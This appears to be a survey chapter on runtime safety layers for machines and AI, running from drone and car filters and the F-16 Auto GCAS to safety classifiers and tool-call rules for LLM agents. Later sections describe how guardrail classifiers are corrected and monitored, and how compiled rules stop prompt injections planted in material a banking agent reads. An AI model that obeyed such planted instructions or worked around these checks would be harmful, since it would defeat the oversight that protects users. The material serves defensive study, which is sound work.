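In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan solve this by simulating a backup controller. Their filter computes how far inside a known safe region the drone would end up if the backup took over now, and uses the result as h. To allow for disturbances, it computes a box containing all the states the drone could reach, and requires the whole box to fit inside the safe region at some point in the simulation. If the optimization problem has no solution, the filter uses the backup controller's command.

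They tested this in flight with two drones whose controller deliberately sent both to the same point. The filter kept them apart. An onboard computer updated the commands 100 times per second, taking under 5 milliseconds to compute the boxes and under 1 millisecond to solve the optimization problem. The drones moved only in a vertical plane, which kept the model to eight state variables. The controller was an ordinary one, not a learned policy.

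### Planning a way out at every step

A *predictive safety filter* doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. At each step, it looks for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N that solves this problem:

minimize |u₀ − u_proposed|²

subject to: every predicted state is allowed, every command is within the machine's limits, and the last state is in a known safe set

The machine carries out only u₀, and the filter then makes a new plan. This resembles Black-Box Simplex, except that the filter can adjust the proposed command instead of just accepting or rejecting it. If the solver fails to find a new plan, the machine can continue with the previous one.

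The safe set at the end can be small and simple, such as standing still for a car or flying in circles for an aeroplane. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a spacecraft has to stay at least half a kilometre from another one. An optimizer searches for a path to an orbit that stays clear of the other craft with the engines off, and a Simplex switch takes over if the proposed command would leave no such path.

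The table compares the designs' acceleration commands, in m/s², when the car is travelling at 20 m/s at each distance and the proposed command is to hold that speed. The switch and the predictive filter act every 0.1 seconds, and the barrier filter uses α = 1.

| Distance to obstacle | Simplex switch | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | −2 | 0 |
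| 30 m | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 26.5 m | −8 | −7.4 | −2 |
| 25 m | −8 | −8 | −8 |

At 26.5 metres, the predictive filter calculates that braking at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second leaves just enough room for an emergency stop, but the next command must then be −8 m/s². This filter keeps the first command as close as possible to the proposal and does not account for how harsh the rest of the plan is, so it can brake almost as abruptly as a switch. Designers can avoid this by also penalizing harsh commands later in the plan, but then the filter intervenes earlier.

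It also needs the most computation of the three. An emergency stop from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, so the plan has to contain at least 25 commands, and the filter has a tenth of a second to choose them all. In nonlinear problems, the solver may not find a safe plan even if one exists.

### The safe set and what it costs

All these designs rely on a set of states from which the machine can stay safe, the continuous version of a shield's winning region. A barrier filter describes this set with a formula prepared in advance, so it can quickly check whether a state is in the set. For complicated machines, such formulas are hard to find and often cover only a small part of the true set.

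The alternative is to simulate a way back to safety while the machine is running. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this handles changing surroundings better, because engineers only need to update the simulation. But it takes more computing power, and small errors in the model matter more the further ahead the simulation runs.

The machine loses performance when the computed set leaves out states that are safe. Hsu and colleagues show that their ideal filter avoids this loss because it uses the largest possible safe set. The best policy behind such a filter does as well as the best safe policy without one. Real filters use smaller sets, so an otherwise excellent policy may have to take a slower route or brake unnecessarily.

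When a machine has several safety layers, each may require different actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to enter a no-fly zone. If separate layers handle the two dangers, the system may avoid the ground first and enter the no-fly zone as a result. A combined layer could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

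### A safety switch in service

The system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016 is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed with Lockheed Martin. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map, and it works like a Simplex switch with a human pilot as the advanced controller.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the F-16 would follow if it started a recovery now. When that path, with a safety buffer, touches the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Pilots can therefore dive steeply at the ground without interference as long as a recovery would still clear it.

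The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical for getting pilots to accept the system. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and it doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed. It also has a setting with smaller buffers for low-level flying.

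To decide what counts as a false alarm, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured the *time available*, which is how long a pilot could still wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery should start with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have reacted by then. The system therefore has a window of 1.5 seconds in which it can act without annoying the pilot or letting the aircraft crash.

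The F-16 system is easier to verify because it uses a single manoeuvre, which pilots recognize from their training. Experimental versions for less agile aircraft choose from three or more manoeuvres. One popular approach is to wait until only one would still work and then use it.

According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. That result alone does not rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.2%, and this limit applies to real emergencies only if the tests resembled them.

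Auto GCAS entered service in September 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then. The page attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying into the ground and claims that the system can prevent 98% of those. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports Lockheed Martin's higher count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

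Such counts require some judgement, because nobody can be sure whether a pilot would have pulled up in time. The EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. A count of saves also doesn't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. Still, the Air Force trusts the system enough to use it widely. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that it was on all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to two more types of aircraft.

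### Learned controllers in the air

Learned controllers are now flying fighter jets too. *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026), from the commercial aviation blog MiGFlug, describes a test of the X-62A, an experimental F-16. An AI agent reportedly dodged a simulated missile while the two pilots on board kept their hands off the controls. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have begun flying F-16s modified to carry AI software. A human supervises these flights and can step in.

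A safe flight supervised by a human pilot doesn't show whether an automatic switch or filter would have intervened at the right time. To judge that, engineers would need to know how often the switch or filter overrode the learned controller, how many of those interventions were unnecessary, and whether any came too late.

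## When the safety layer depends on learned perception

The braking filter in the previous section calculates its limit from the distance to the obstacle, which it assumes is correct. In many cars, this distance comes from a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images. Suppose an obstacle is 30 metres away and the network estimates 45. At 20 m/s, the filter lets the car hold its speed, although the car should be braking at 6 m/s² or more at 30 metres. The filter's guarantee then doesn't cover the real car, which has 15 metres less room than the filter assumes.

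The general formula for a safety layer, action = S(s, π(s)), leaves this problem out because it contains the true state s. A real safety layer gets an estimate, ŝ:

action = S(ŝ, π(ŝ))

Any guarantee for the real system therefore needs a limit on how far ŝ can be from s.

### A safe distance for cars

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a set of rules for driverless cars from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) note that no car can rule out every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. They therefore designed RSS to ensure that the car never causes an accident. Its five rules cover rear-end collisions, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others cause.

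The rule against hitting the car ahead requires a minimum distance:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that during the response time the rear car accelerates at no more than a, then brakes at b_r or harder, and that the front car never brakes harder than b_f. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, d_min is 0.

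Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, so the values here are only illustrative. Take two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 5 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s²:

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres

When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. Like the original proof, this one is about cars in a model and doesn't cover faulty sensors.

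A larger b_f makes the rule more cautious. An infinite b_f amounts to assuming that every car ahead is standing still, which raises the minimum distance in the example to 54.35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

*Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out that the RSS formula also doesn't cover cases where the rear car can brake harder than the car ahead. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². Ignoring the response time, the rear car needs 56 metres to stop and the front car needs 67, so the formula gives a minimum distance of 0. But the rear car is faster for the first two seconds and gains 10 metres in that time. If it starts less than 10 metres behind, it hits the front car while both are still moving.

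### Adding the perception error to the margin

Suppose engineers can show that the reported distance is never more than ε too large. The car can then subtract ε before it applies the rule:

reported distance − ε ≥ d_min

With ε = 3 metres, the car in the example has to keep a reported distance of 32.35 metres instead of 29.35. The speed of the car ahead is also an estimate. If that car may be travelling at 18 m/s when the system reports 20, its stopping distance could be 20.25 metres instead of 25, which raises the required distance by another 4.75 metres, to 37.1. Slow perception increases the distance further by lengthening ρ, and an extra tenth of a second adds about 3 metres.

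If the network misses the car ahead completely, no value of ε helps, because there is no reported distance to correct. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) warns that failed detections can severely impair the safety of a controller that relies on detection. The paper's guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how many observations the robot gathers as it moves.

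Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this with redundancy. They propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. Their target is one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, which would take about 30 billion miles to confirm on the road. If two subsystems each miss a dangerous object about once in 30,000 hours, and their misses are independent, both miss in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check each subsystem's rate with far less data, around 100,000 hours by the paper's estimate. The independence assumption is the weak point, because heavy fog can affect several sensors at once.

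A system can also adjust its margin while driving. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) uses a network to estimate how much grip the car ahead has, which limits b_f. With less grip, the front car takes longer to stop, so the rear car can follow more closely. The dangerous error is therefore to underestimate the grip. If the network's estimate lowers b_f from 8 to 6 m/s², d_min falls to 21 metres. If the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², a rear car at that distance is more than 8 metres too close.

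Groß and colleagues describe two basic ways to handle this. An *uncertainty supervisor* uses the estimate only if the chance that it is too low is small enough, and otherwise assumes the worst case. A *safety margin selector* gets a probability for each possible value and picks one that is unlikely to be too low, such as 7 m/s², which gives a distance of 25.8 metres. Either method can tolerate more uncertainty in some situations, such as at very low speeds, where a collision does less damage.

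*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of RSS for uncertain perception in general. The perception system outputs a set of possible scenes, and the car may take an action only if it is safe in all of them. The action is then at least as likely to be safe as the set is to contain the real scene. If the set contains the real scene 99% of the time, a car that makes ten decisions per second would still face about 360 scenes per hour that were not in its set.

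### Correcting perception towards the worst case

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, learn such sets from data. They simulated a car following another along a lane. One network finds the car ahead and another finds the lane markings. Together with a depth camera, the networks estimate the distance to the car ahead, the offset from the centre of the lane and the angle to the lane. The simulator's true values serve as the trusted reference. The team drove for three hours in 20 weather conditions and collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs.

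They used these pairs to train a *Bayesian neural network*, whose weights are random variables instead of fixed numbers. The program queries the network many times with the same perception output and gets a slightly different state each time. These states form the set that could have produced the output. Miao and colleagues call this set the preimage of a *perception contract*, which lists the outputs that perception may produce in each true state.

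The program then removes any states from which safety is no longer possible and picks the riskiest one left, the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane. The controller acts as if the car were in that state. If perception reports a distance of 30 metres and the set contains 24, 27 and 31, the controller acts as if the distance were 24 metres. Earlier correction layers were designed to be as accurate as possible, but this one is deliberately pessimistic.

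Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under these assumptions:

- The controller is safe with perfect perception.
- The set always contains the true state.
- A command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state.

The chosen state is at least as risky as the true one, so any command that is safe in the chosen state is also safe in the true one.

The assumption about risk is reasonable for distances, because braking hard enough for a car 24 metres ahead is also enough for one at 30. It is doubtful for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane should steer right, which is the wrong command if the car is really near the right edge. When the set contains both positions, acting on the riskier one could steer the car the wrong way. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk formula by trial and error to satisfy this assumption, but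 didn't prove that the weights do so.

The team tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With learned perception, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies, and either hit the car ahead or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the nine in clear weather stayed safe. Runs with the correction took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car didn't become safer by driving much more slowly.

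| Weather | Steering controller | Safe with learned perception | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | All three | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Fog and rain | Pure Pursuit | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Fog and rain | Stanley | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Fog and rain | Simple geometric | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state was outside the predicted set. The theorem doesn't apply at those moments, because the controller may be preparing for a state that is less dangerous than the real one. The set contained the true state 91.2% of the time on data the Bayesian network hadn't seen in training, but the theorem requires 100%. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the sets from data has this problem.

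Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, and seven happened on the road that curves left. One possible reason is that the training data came from a controller that drove safely, so, as with nudging, they contain few examples of a car already in trouble. The 91.2% figure suggests that the true state was sometimes outside the set even in the 33 successful runs. If so, the theorem can't fully explain why they succeeded.

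### Rules around an end-to-end driver

*End-to-end* driving systems use one large network to turn sensor data into a planned path or a driving command. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety layer to one such system, TransFuser v6, without retraining it. "Neuro-symbolic" here means that a neural network proposes a command and explicit rules check it.

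Four of the rules, for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians, limit the throttle and can force the car to brake. The fifth limits steering. At most speeds, this limit is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts the permitted steering to a quarter. The guard then carries out the permitted command closest to the network's proposal, as a barrier filter does.

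The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS. The rule for red lights starts from the highest speed at which the car can still stop in the available distance d:

safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × d)

With a stop line 18 metres away and a braking rate of 4 m/s², the safe speed is 12 m/s. The guard subtracts the car's speed from the safe speed and divides by a constant to get the highest permitted command, where 1 is full throttle and −1 is full braking. If the constant is 2 m/s, a car at 13 m/s has to brake at half strength or more. At exactly 12 m/s the limit is 0, so the car can coast, and the guard requires braking only once the car exceeds the safe speed. The rule therefore relies on a cautious braking rate and a buffer in the distance d to stop the car in time.

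Most of the guard's inputs come from the network it is supposed to check. The network supplies the detected objects, an overhead map of the surroundings, and its planned path. Radar is the main exception, and it can detect something solid ahead even if the network doesn't recognize it. In one test, the network steered towards a painted wall that it had mistaken for open road, and the radar check stopped the car. However, radar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so if the network misses a red light, the guard won't brake for it.

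The obstacle rule also depends on the network's plan, so a bad plan can weaken the check on it. The rule ignores objects outside a corridor around the planned path to avoid braking for parked cars. When the plan steers around an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor so that the rule doesn't block the manoeuvre.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in simulation on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and hazard, but one uses familiar objects and the other changes their appearance and arrangement. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes cleanly. The driving score measures progress along the route, with deductions for infractions.

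| Scenes | Guard | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | No | 90.2 | 93.3% |
| Familiar | Yes | 86.7 | 92.3% |
| Changed | No | 79.5 | 70.7% |
| Changed | Yes | 80.0 | 81.3% |

The reported 15% improvement on changed scenes is relative; the success rate rose by 10.6 percentage points. The results without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version itself. Both used the same network weights and test rules, but other differences between the two setups could account for some of the improvement.

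Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The team drove each route three times, for 300 runs in total, so vehicle collisions fell only from about 14 to 10, which could easily be chance.

With the guard, the car made less progress. Infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. In one case, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car until time ran out, because it can block a dangerous plan but cannot make a better one. Performance suffered more in Bench2Drive, a separate test with familiar scenarios, where the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, meaning the car failed about five times as often with the guard.

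Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that driving scores treat caution unfairly, because a car that crashes late in a route can score higher than one that waits for a gap. They want benchmarks to classify cautious stops separately from collisions. That is reasonable for a car waiting at a junction, but a car that stops in a moving lane can cause a collision itself.

Two other entries on the leaderboard get the true state of the scene from the simulator. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, which suggests that rules work well when perception is perfect. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, succeeded on 58.0%, so poor planning can still cause failures even with perfect perception.

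### Paired systems in production cars

Several companies say they run a learned driving system alongside a separate safety system. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* describes RSS as a layer separate from the AI that makes driving decisions.

NVIDIA (2025) shows a design similar to Simplex in a product brief for Halos, its vehicle safety system. An end-to-end model runs beside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning. The controls receive either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end system does the core driving and the conventional one adds redundancy and guardrails.

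NVIDIA's conventional system has its own perception, so it doesn't have to rely on the end-to-end model's view of the scene, whereas the neuro-symbolic guard mostly does. In June 2026, NVIDIA described its guardrails, including perception, as deterministic, rule-based functions. A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test, but the output can still be wrong if the sensors miss something.

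Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says a separate layer in the company's robotaxis verifies the paths the learned driver proposes. Waymo (2026) calls this layer an AI-based safety system, so it isn't simply a set of rules. An AI-based checker can't catch a mistake that it also makes, so its value depends on how much its errors overlap with the driver's. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software argues that competitors' reliance on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument.

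All of these descriptions come from the companies themselves. There is some outside evidence for the CLA, which Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety programme, named its best performer of 2025. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, credits NVIDIA's software with contributing to that result. But Euro NCAP rates the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash. Its tests of emergency braking and lane keeping show that those functions work in the test scenarios, but they don't measure how much the second driving system adds to the first.

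Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, also cites assessments by two inspection companies. TÜV Rheinland checked the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems, and TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process. The operating system meets the strictest level of ISO 26262, a standard for preventing dangerous hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can fully meet that standard and still crash because its software made a bad driving decision.

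## Corrections and rules around language models

A safety rule for driving can block a command because physics predicts where the car will be two seconds later. Nobody can calculate what a reader will do with a paragraph, so engineers who work with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, rarely have the model of the environment that a shield needs. Their trusted reference is also weaker, because it is usually a set of human labels or a written policy, and two careful people can read the same policy differently.

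Both designs still appear around language models. An early correction layer was *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a separate model that takes a question and another model's answer and writes an improved answer. It learned from answers paired with corrected versions. Some newer correction layers change only a yes-or-no verdict.

### Correcting a safety classifier

Many applications run each prompt and response through a *safety classifier*, a model that labels the pair safe or unsafe so the application can block unsafe pairs. The classifier applies the policy its developers trained into it, which may differ from the policy of the company using it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) correct the classifier's verdicts without retraining it.

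Their trusted reference is another LLM, GPT-5-Nano, which judged about 28,000 prompt-response pairs according to a written policy. They call the share of verdicts that match the judge's labels *adherence*. The correction works as follows:

1. The classifier processes a pair and gives its verdict.
2. The program copies the classifier's internal state, a list z of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers.
3. A small formula, called a *probe*, converts z into the probability that the verdict is correct.
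4. If the probability is below 0.5, the program flips the verdict.

The probe is a logistic regression:

probability correct = 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and a final step calibrates the probabilities to observed frequencies on separate examples. This can work because the classifiers are language models, and their internal state contains more information about the text than the verdict uses.

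There are two probes, one for safe verdicts and one for unsafe verdicts. A wrong safe verdict misses a violation, while a wrong unsafe verdict blocks something harmless. A mention of a weapon, for example, may make a safe verdict more doubtful and an unsafe verdict less so. Using separate probes raised adherence in all 60 comparisons with a single shared probe.

Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two public datasets. In the table, "violations caught" is the share of violations the classifier missed that the correction then found, and the arrows show results before and after correction.

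| Dataset | Classifier | Adherence | Violations caught | Harmless pairs blocked | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4 → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9 → 8.0% | 89.2 → 92.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6 → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0 → 6.7% | 91.7 → 92.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7 → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8 → 8.8% | 81.3 → 91.6% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3 → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1 → 2.6% | 95.0 → 94.6% |
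| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8 → 2.6% | 98.7 → 95.7% |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8 → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5 → 2.8% | 90.3 → 93.8% |

Adherence rose in all six cases, but in three the corrected classifier also blocked more harmless pairs. Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF had the largest gain in adherence and the largest increase in harmless pairs blocked.

The last column uses labels from human annotators, which played no part in training the probes. Agreement with these labels fell in two cases. For WildGuard on WildGuardMix, disagreements more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.3%. The correction pulled WildGuard towards the judge, which agrees with the annotators on only 93.0% of that dataset, less often than WildGuard already did. WildGuard's starting score may be inflated, though, because its training data included part of the same dataset.

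A company may also want to depart from the annotators' labels. The policy in this test had a clause against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver were not trained on this clause, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their detection rate was about 12 points lower for violations of it than for other violations. The correction brought the rate to within 1.8 points of the rate for the other clauses.

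### Watching for change with the same probabilities

If the probabilities are accurate, their average equals the share of correct verdicts, so when 1,000 safe verdicts have an average probability of 0.97, about 30 are wrong. Sandoval and Topcu use this to watch for distribution shift without new labels. Their monitor counts how often the probability falls below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for safe and unsafe verdicts, and raises an alarm when a count stays above its usual level. The share of blocked pairs would be a poor substitute, because violations the classifier misses don't change it.

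They tested the monitor with Llama-Guard-3 by adding pairs from a category of harm that the probes had not seen in training. The category's share of the traffic rose gradually from 0 to 30%. In ten runs for each of ten categories, the monitor always raised an alarm, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs (16%) without any change, within the 30% the designers had allowed.

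A standard statistical test on the classifier's confidence scores did about as well. It detected all 100 changes, though slightly later, at a typical share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms. The internal state mattered much more for the corrections. With only the confidence score, the correction for Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF caught 22% of missed violations, compared with 70% when it used the internal state.

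A shift can also make the probabilities inaccurate, so adherence may have fallen even without an alarm. These tests used simulated changes and only English exchanges of one prompt and one response.

### Judging a guardrail from outside

A company that rents its safety classifier as an online service usually can't see the classifier's internal state. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need it. A separate model receives the text and the verdict of the classifier (called a *guardrail* in the paper) and estimates whether the verdict is correct. The method is meant for services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' text, so all the training labels come from public data.

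Sandoval and Topcu's main results come from training and testing on different items from the same dataset. For a harder test, Faulkner and colleagues collected 13 datasets, trained on 12 and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set once. The table shows how often the separate model judged a verdict correctly, averaged over the 13 datasets. The first column of results is the accuracy of always trusting the guardrail.

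| Guardrail | Always trust it | GPT-5.4 with ten examples | Fine-tuned smaller LLM | Small network | Small network, scrambled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% | 72% |

The columns for GPT-5.4 and the fine-tuned LLM show the best of three versions. The last column is for services where even software is not allowed to access the original text, so the network gets only a noisy bit string derived from it.

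Because a verdict has only two values, these figures are also the accuracy an operator would get by flipping every verdict the separate model considers wrong. For Granite Guardian, the gain is up to 26 percentage points. But GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than the guardrails, and judging whether a verdict is correct amounts to judging the text again, so some of the gain may come from using a better model. The figures are also averages, and results vary widely between datasets. The best GPT-5.4 version for Qwen3Guard improved accuracy on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

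The estimated probabilities were unreliable on unfamiliar datasets. Of the versions that produce probabilities, even the best differed from the observed accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Sandoval and Topcu's probes differed by only 1.1 to 1.4 points on familiar data, though the models and datasets differ too much for a direct comparison. A threshold of 0.5 has little meaning if the probabilities are off by 21 points.

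Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the estimated probabilities to rank Qwen3Guard's verdicts rather than to measure their accuracy. When they sorted the verdicts by probability, 10% of the top 36% were wrong, compared with at least a third of all verdicts. An operator could accept the top group and send the rest to a more expensive check. Choosing a cut-off with a known error rate still requires some labelled examples from the new data.

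### Rules for an agent's tool calls

Some language models, called LLM *agents*, can also act by calling tools, such as a payment service, a customer database or a robot arm. A tool call consists of a name and a few arguments, for example a transfer of $100 to Bob. Ordinary code can inspect the call before it runs, which makes a fixed safety layer possible again.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule three main parts. Their example, in plain words, is:

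trigger: the agent is about to transfer money

check: the recipient is not a family member

enforce: ask the user to confirm

The software can apply rules before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes its task. Depending on the rule, the software can consult the user, stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or prompt the language model to reconsider.

A rule like this can give a worst-case guarantee. No transfer to someone outside the family list goes ahead without confirmation, whatever the model writes, as long as every transfer passes through the check and the list is correct. The guarantee is narrower than a shield's, because AgentSpec doesn't calculate whether a safe action will still be available later.

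Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot. The robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without the rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. If the list leaves out an object that may get wet, the rule blocks a safe action rather than allowing a dangerous one.

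In 750 tests that gave risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs code, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. In two categories, with 58 attempts in total, the code didn't contain the flaw that the test had asked for. Excluding those leaves 333 of 364, or 91%, which matches the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. They had written the rules from the dataset's descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody has described.

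Each check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds for a task.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, and companies already have policies in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues asked an LLM to write AgentSpec rules, with mixed results. When given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, the LLM wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

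In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that such faults are common and that simple code can catch many of them. In their system, an LLM extracts candidate rules from a policy, and a program compares each candidate with the definitions of the available tools. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The LLM turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have authenticated a user or used any tool. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates for an airline's policy and 13% for a retailer's. The airline's 79 candidates ended up as 10 rules.

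Some rules are well formed but wrong. To find these, Yu and colleagues replay old conversations and count how often a rule would have blocked a call in a conversation that ended well. During development, they found a rule this way that would have blocked 96% of such calls.

They tested the finished rules on simulated customer service. The table counts calls that change something, such as a booking.

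| Policy | Rules | Calls | Violations | Calls that followed the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 119 |
| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 113 |
| Retail | No | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 423 |
| Retail | Yes | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 542 |

For the airline, the rules mostly removed violations, since the number of calls that followed the policy hardly changed. Before the rules were added, the violation rate was 66.3% under a strict reading of the policy's requirement that customers confirm each change, and 36.8% under a looser reading.

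The rules also made the agent more likely to complete the same airline task several times in a row. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that blocking actions can help an agent succeed because a forbidden change to the customer's records can make the task impossible to complete. Yu and colleagues report that the paper's four hand-written checks raised a small model's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

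In a banking test, rules did block legitimate work. The test includes *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in material that the agent reads. Without rules, 46.5% of these attacks succeeded, and with the compiled rules none did. But the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks without attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. One rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before, so it blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. Because the test has just 16 tasks, the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 21 points. Progent, a rival system in which an LLM writes new rules for each request, let 5.6% of attacks through and completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues, all three of whom work for the company behind NOMOS, ran this comparison themselves.

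The camera-based driving guard described earlier took most of its inputs from the network it was checking. NOMOS avoids this by taking facts only from the user's messages and the tools' results. If the agent claims that a customer has agreed to a change, that claim isn't enough to satisfy a rule requiring the customer's agreement.

### Actions and meanings

Code can check a rule about an action, such as "transfers over $500 need approval", if it has access to the amount and a record of approvals. Applying the rule "emails must not be misleading" requires a judgement about meaning. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) places judgements about free text outside what its formal rules can check.

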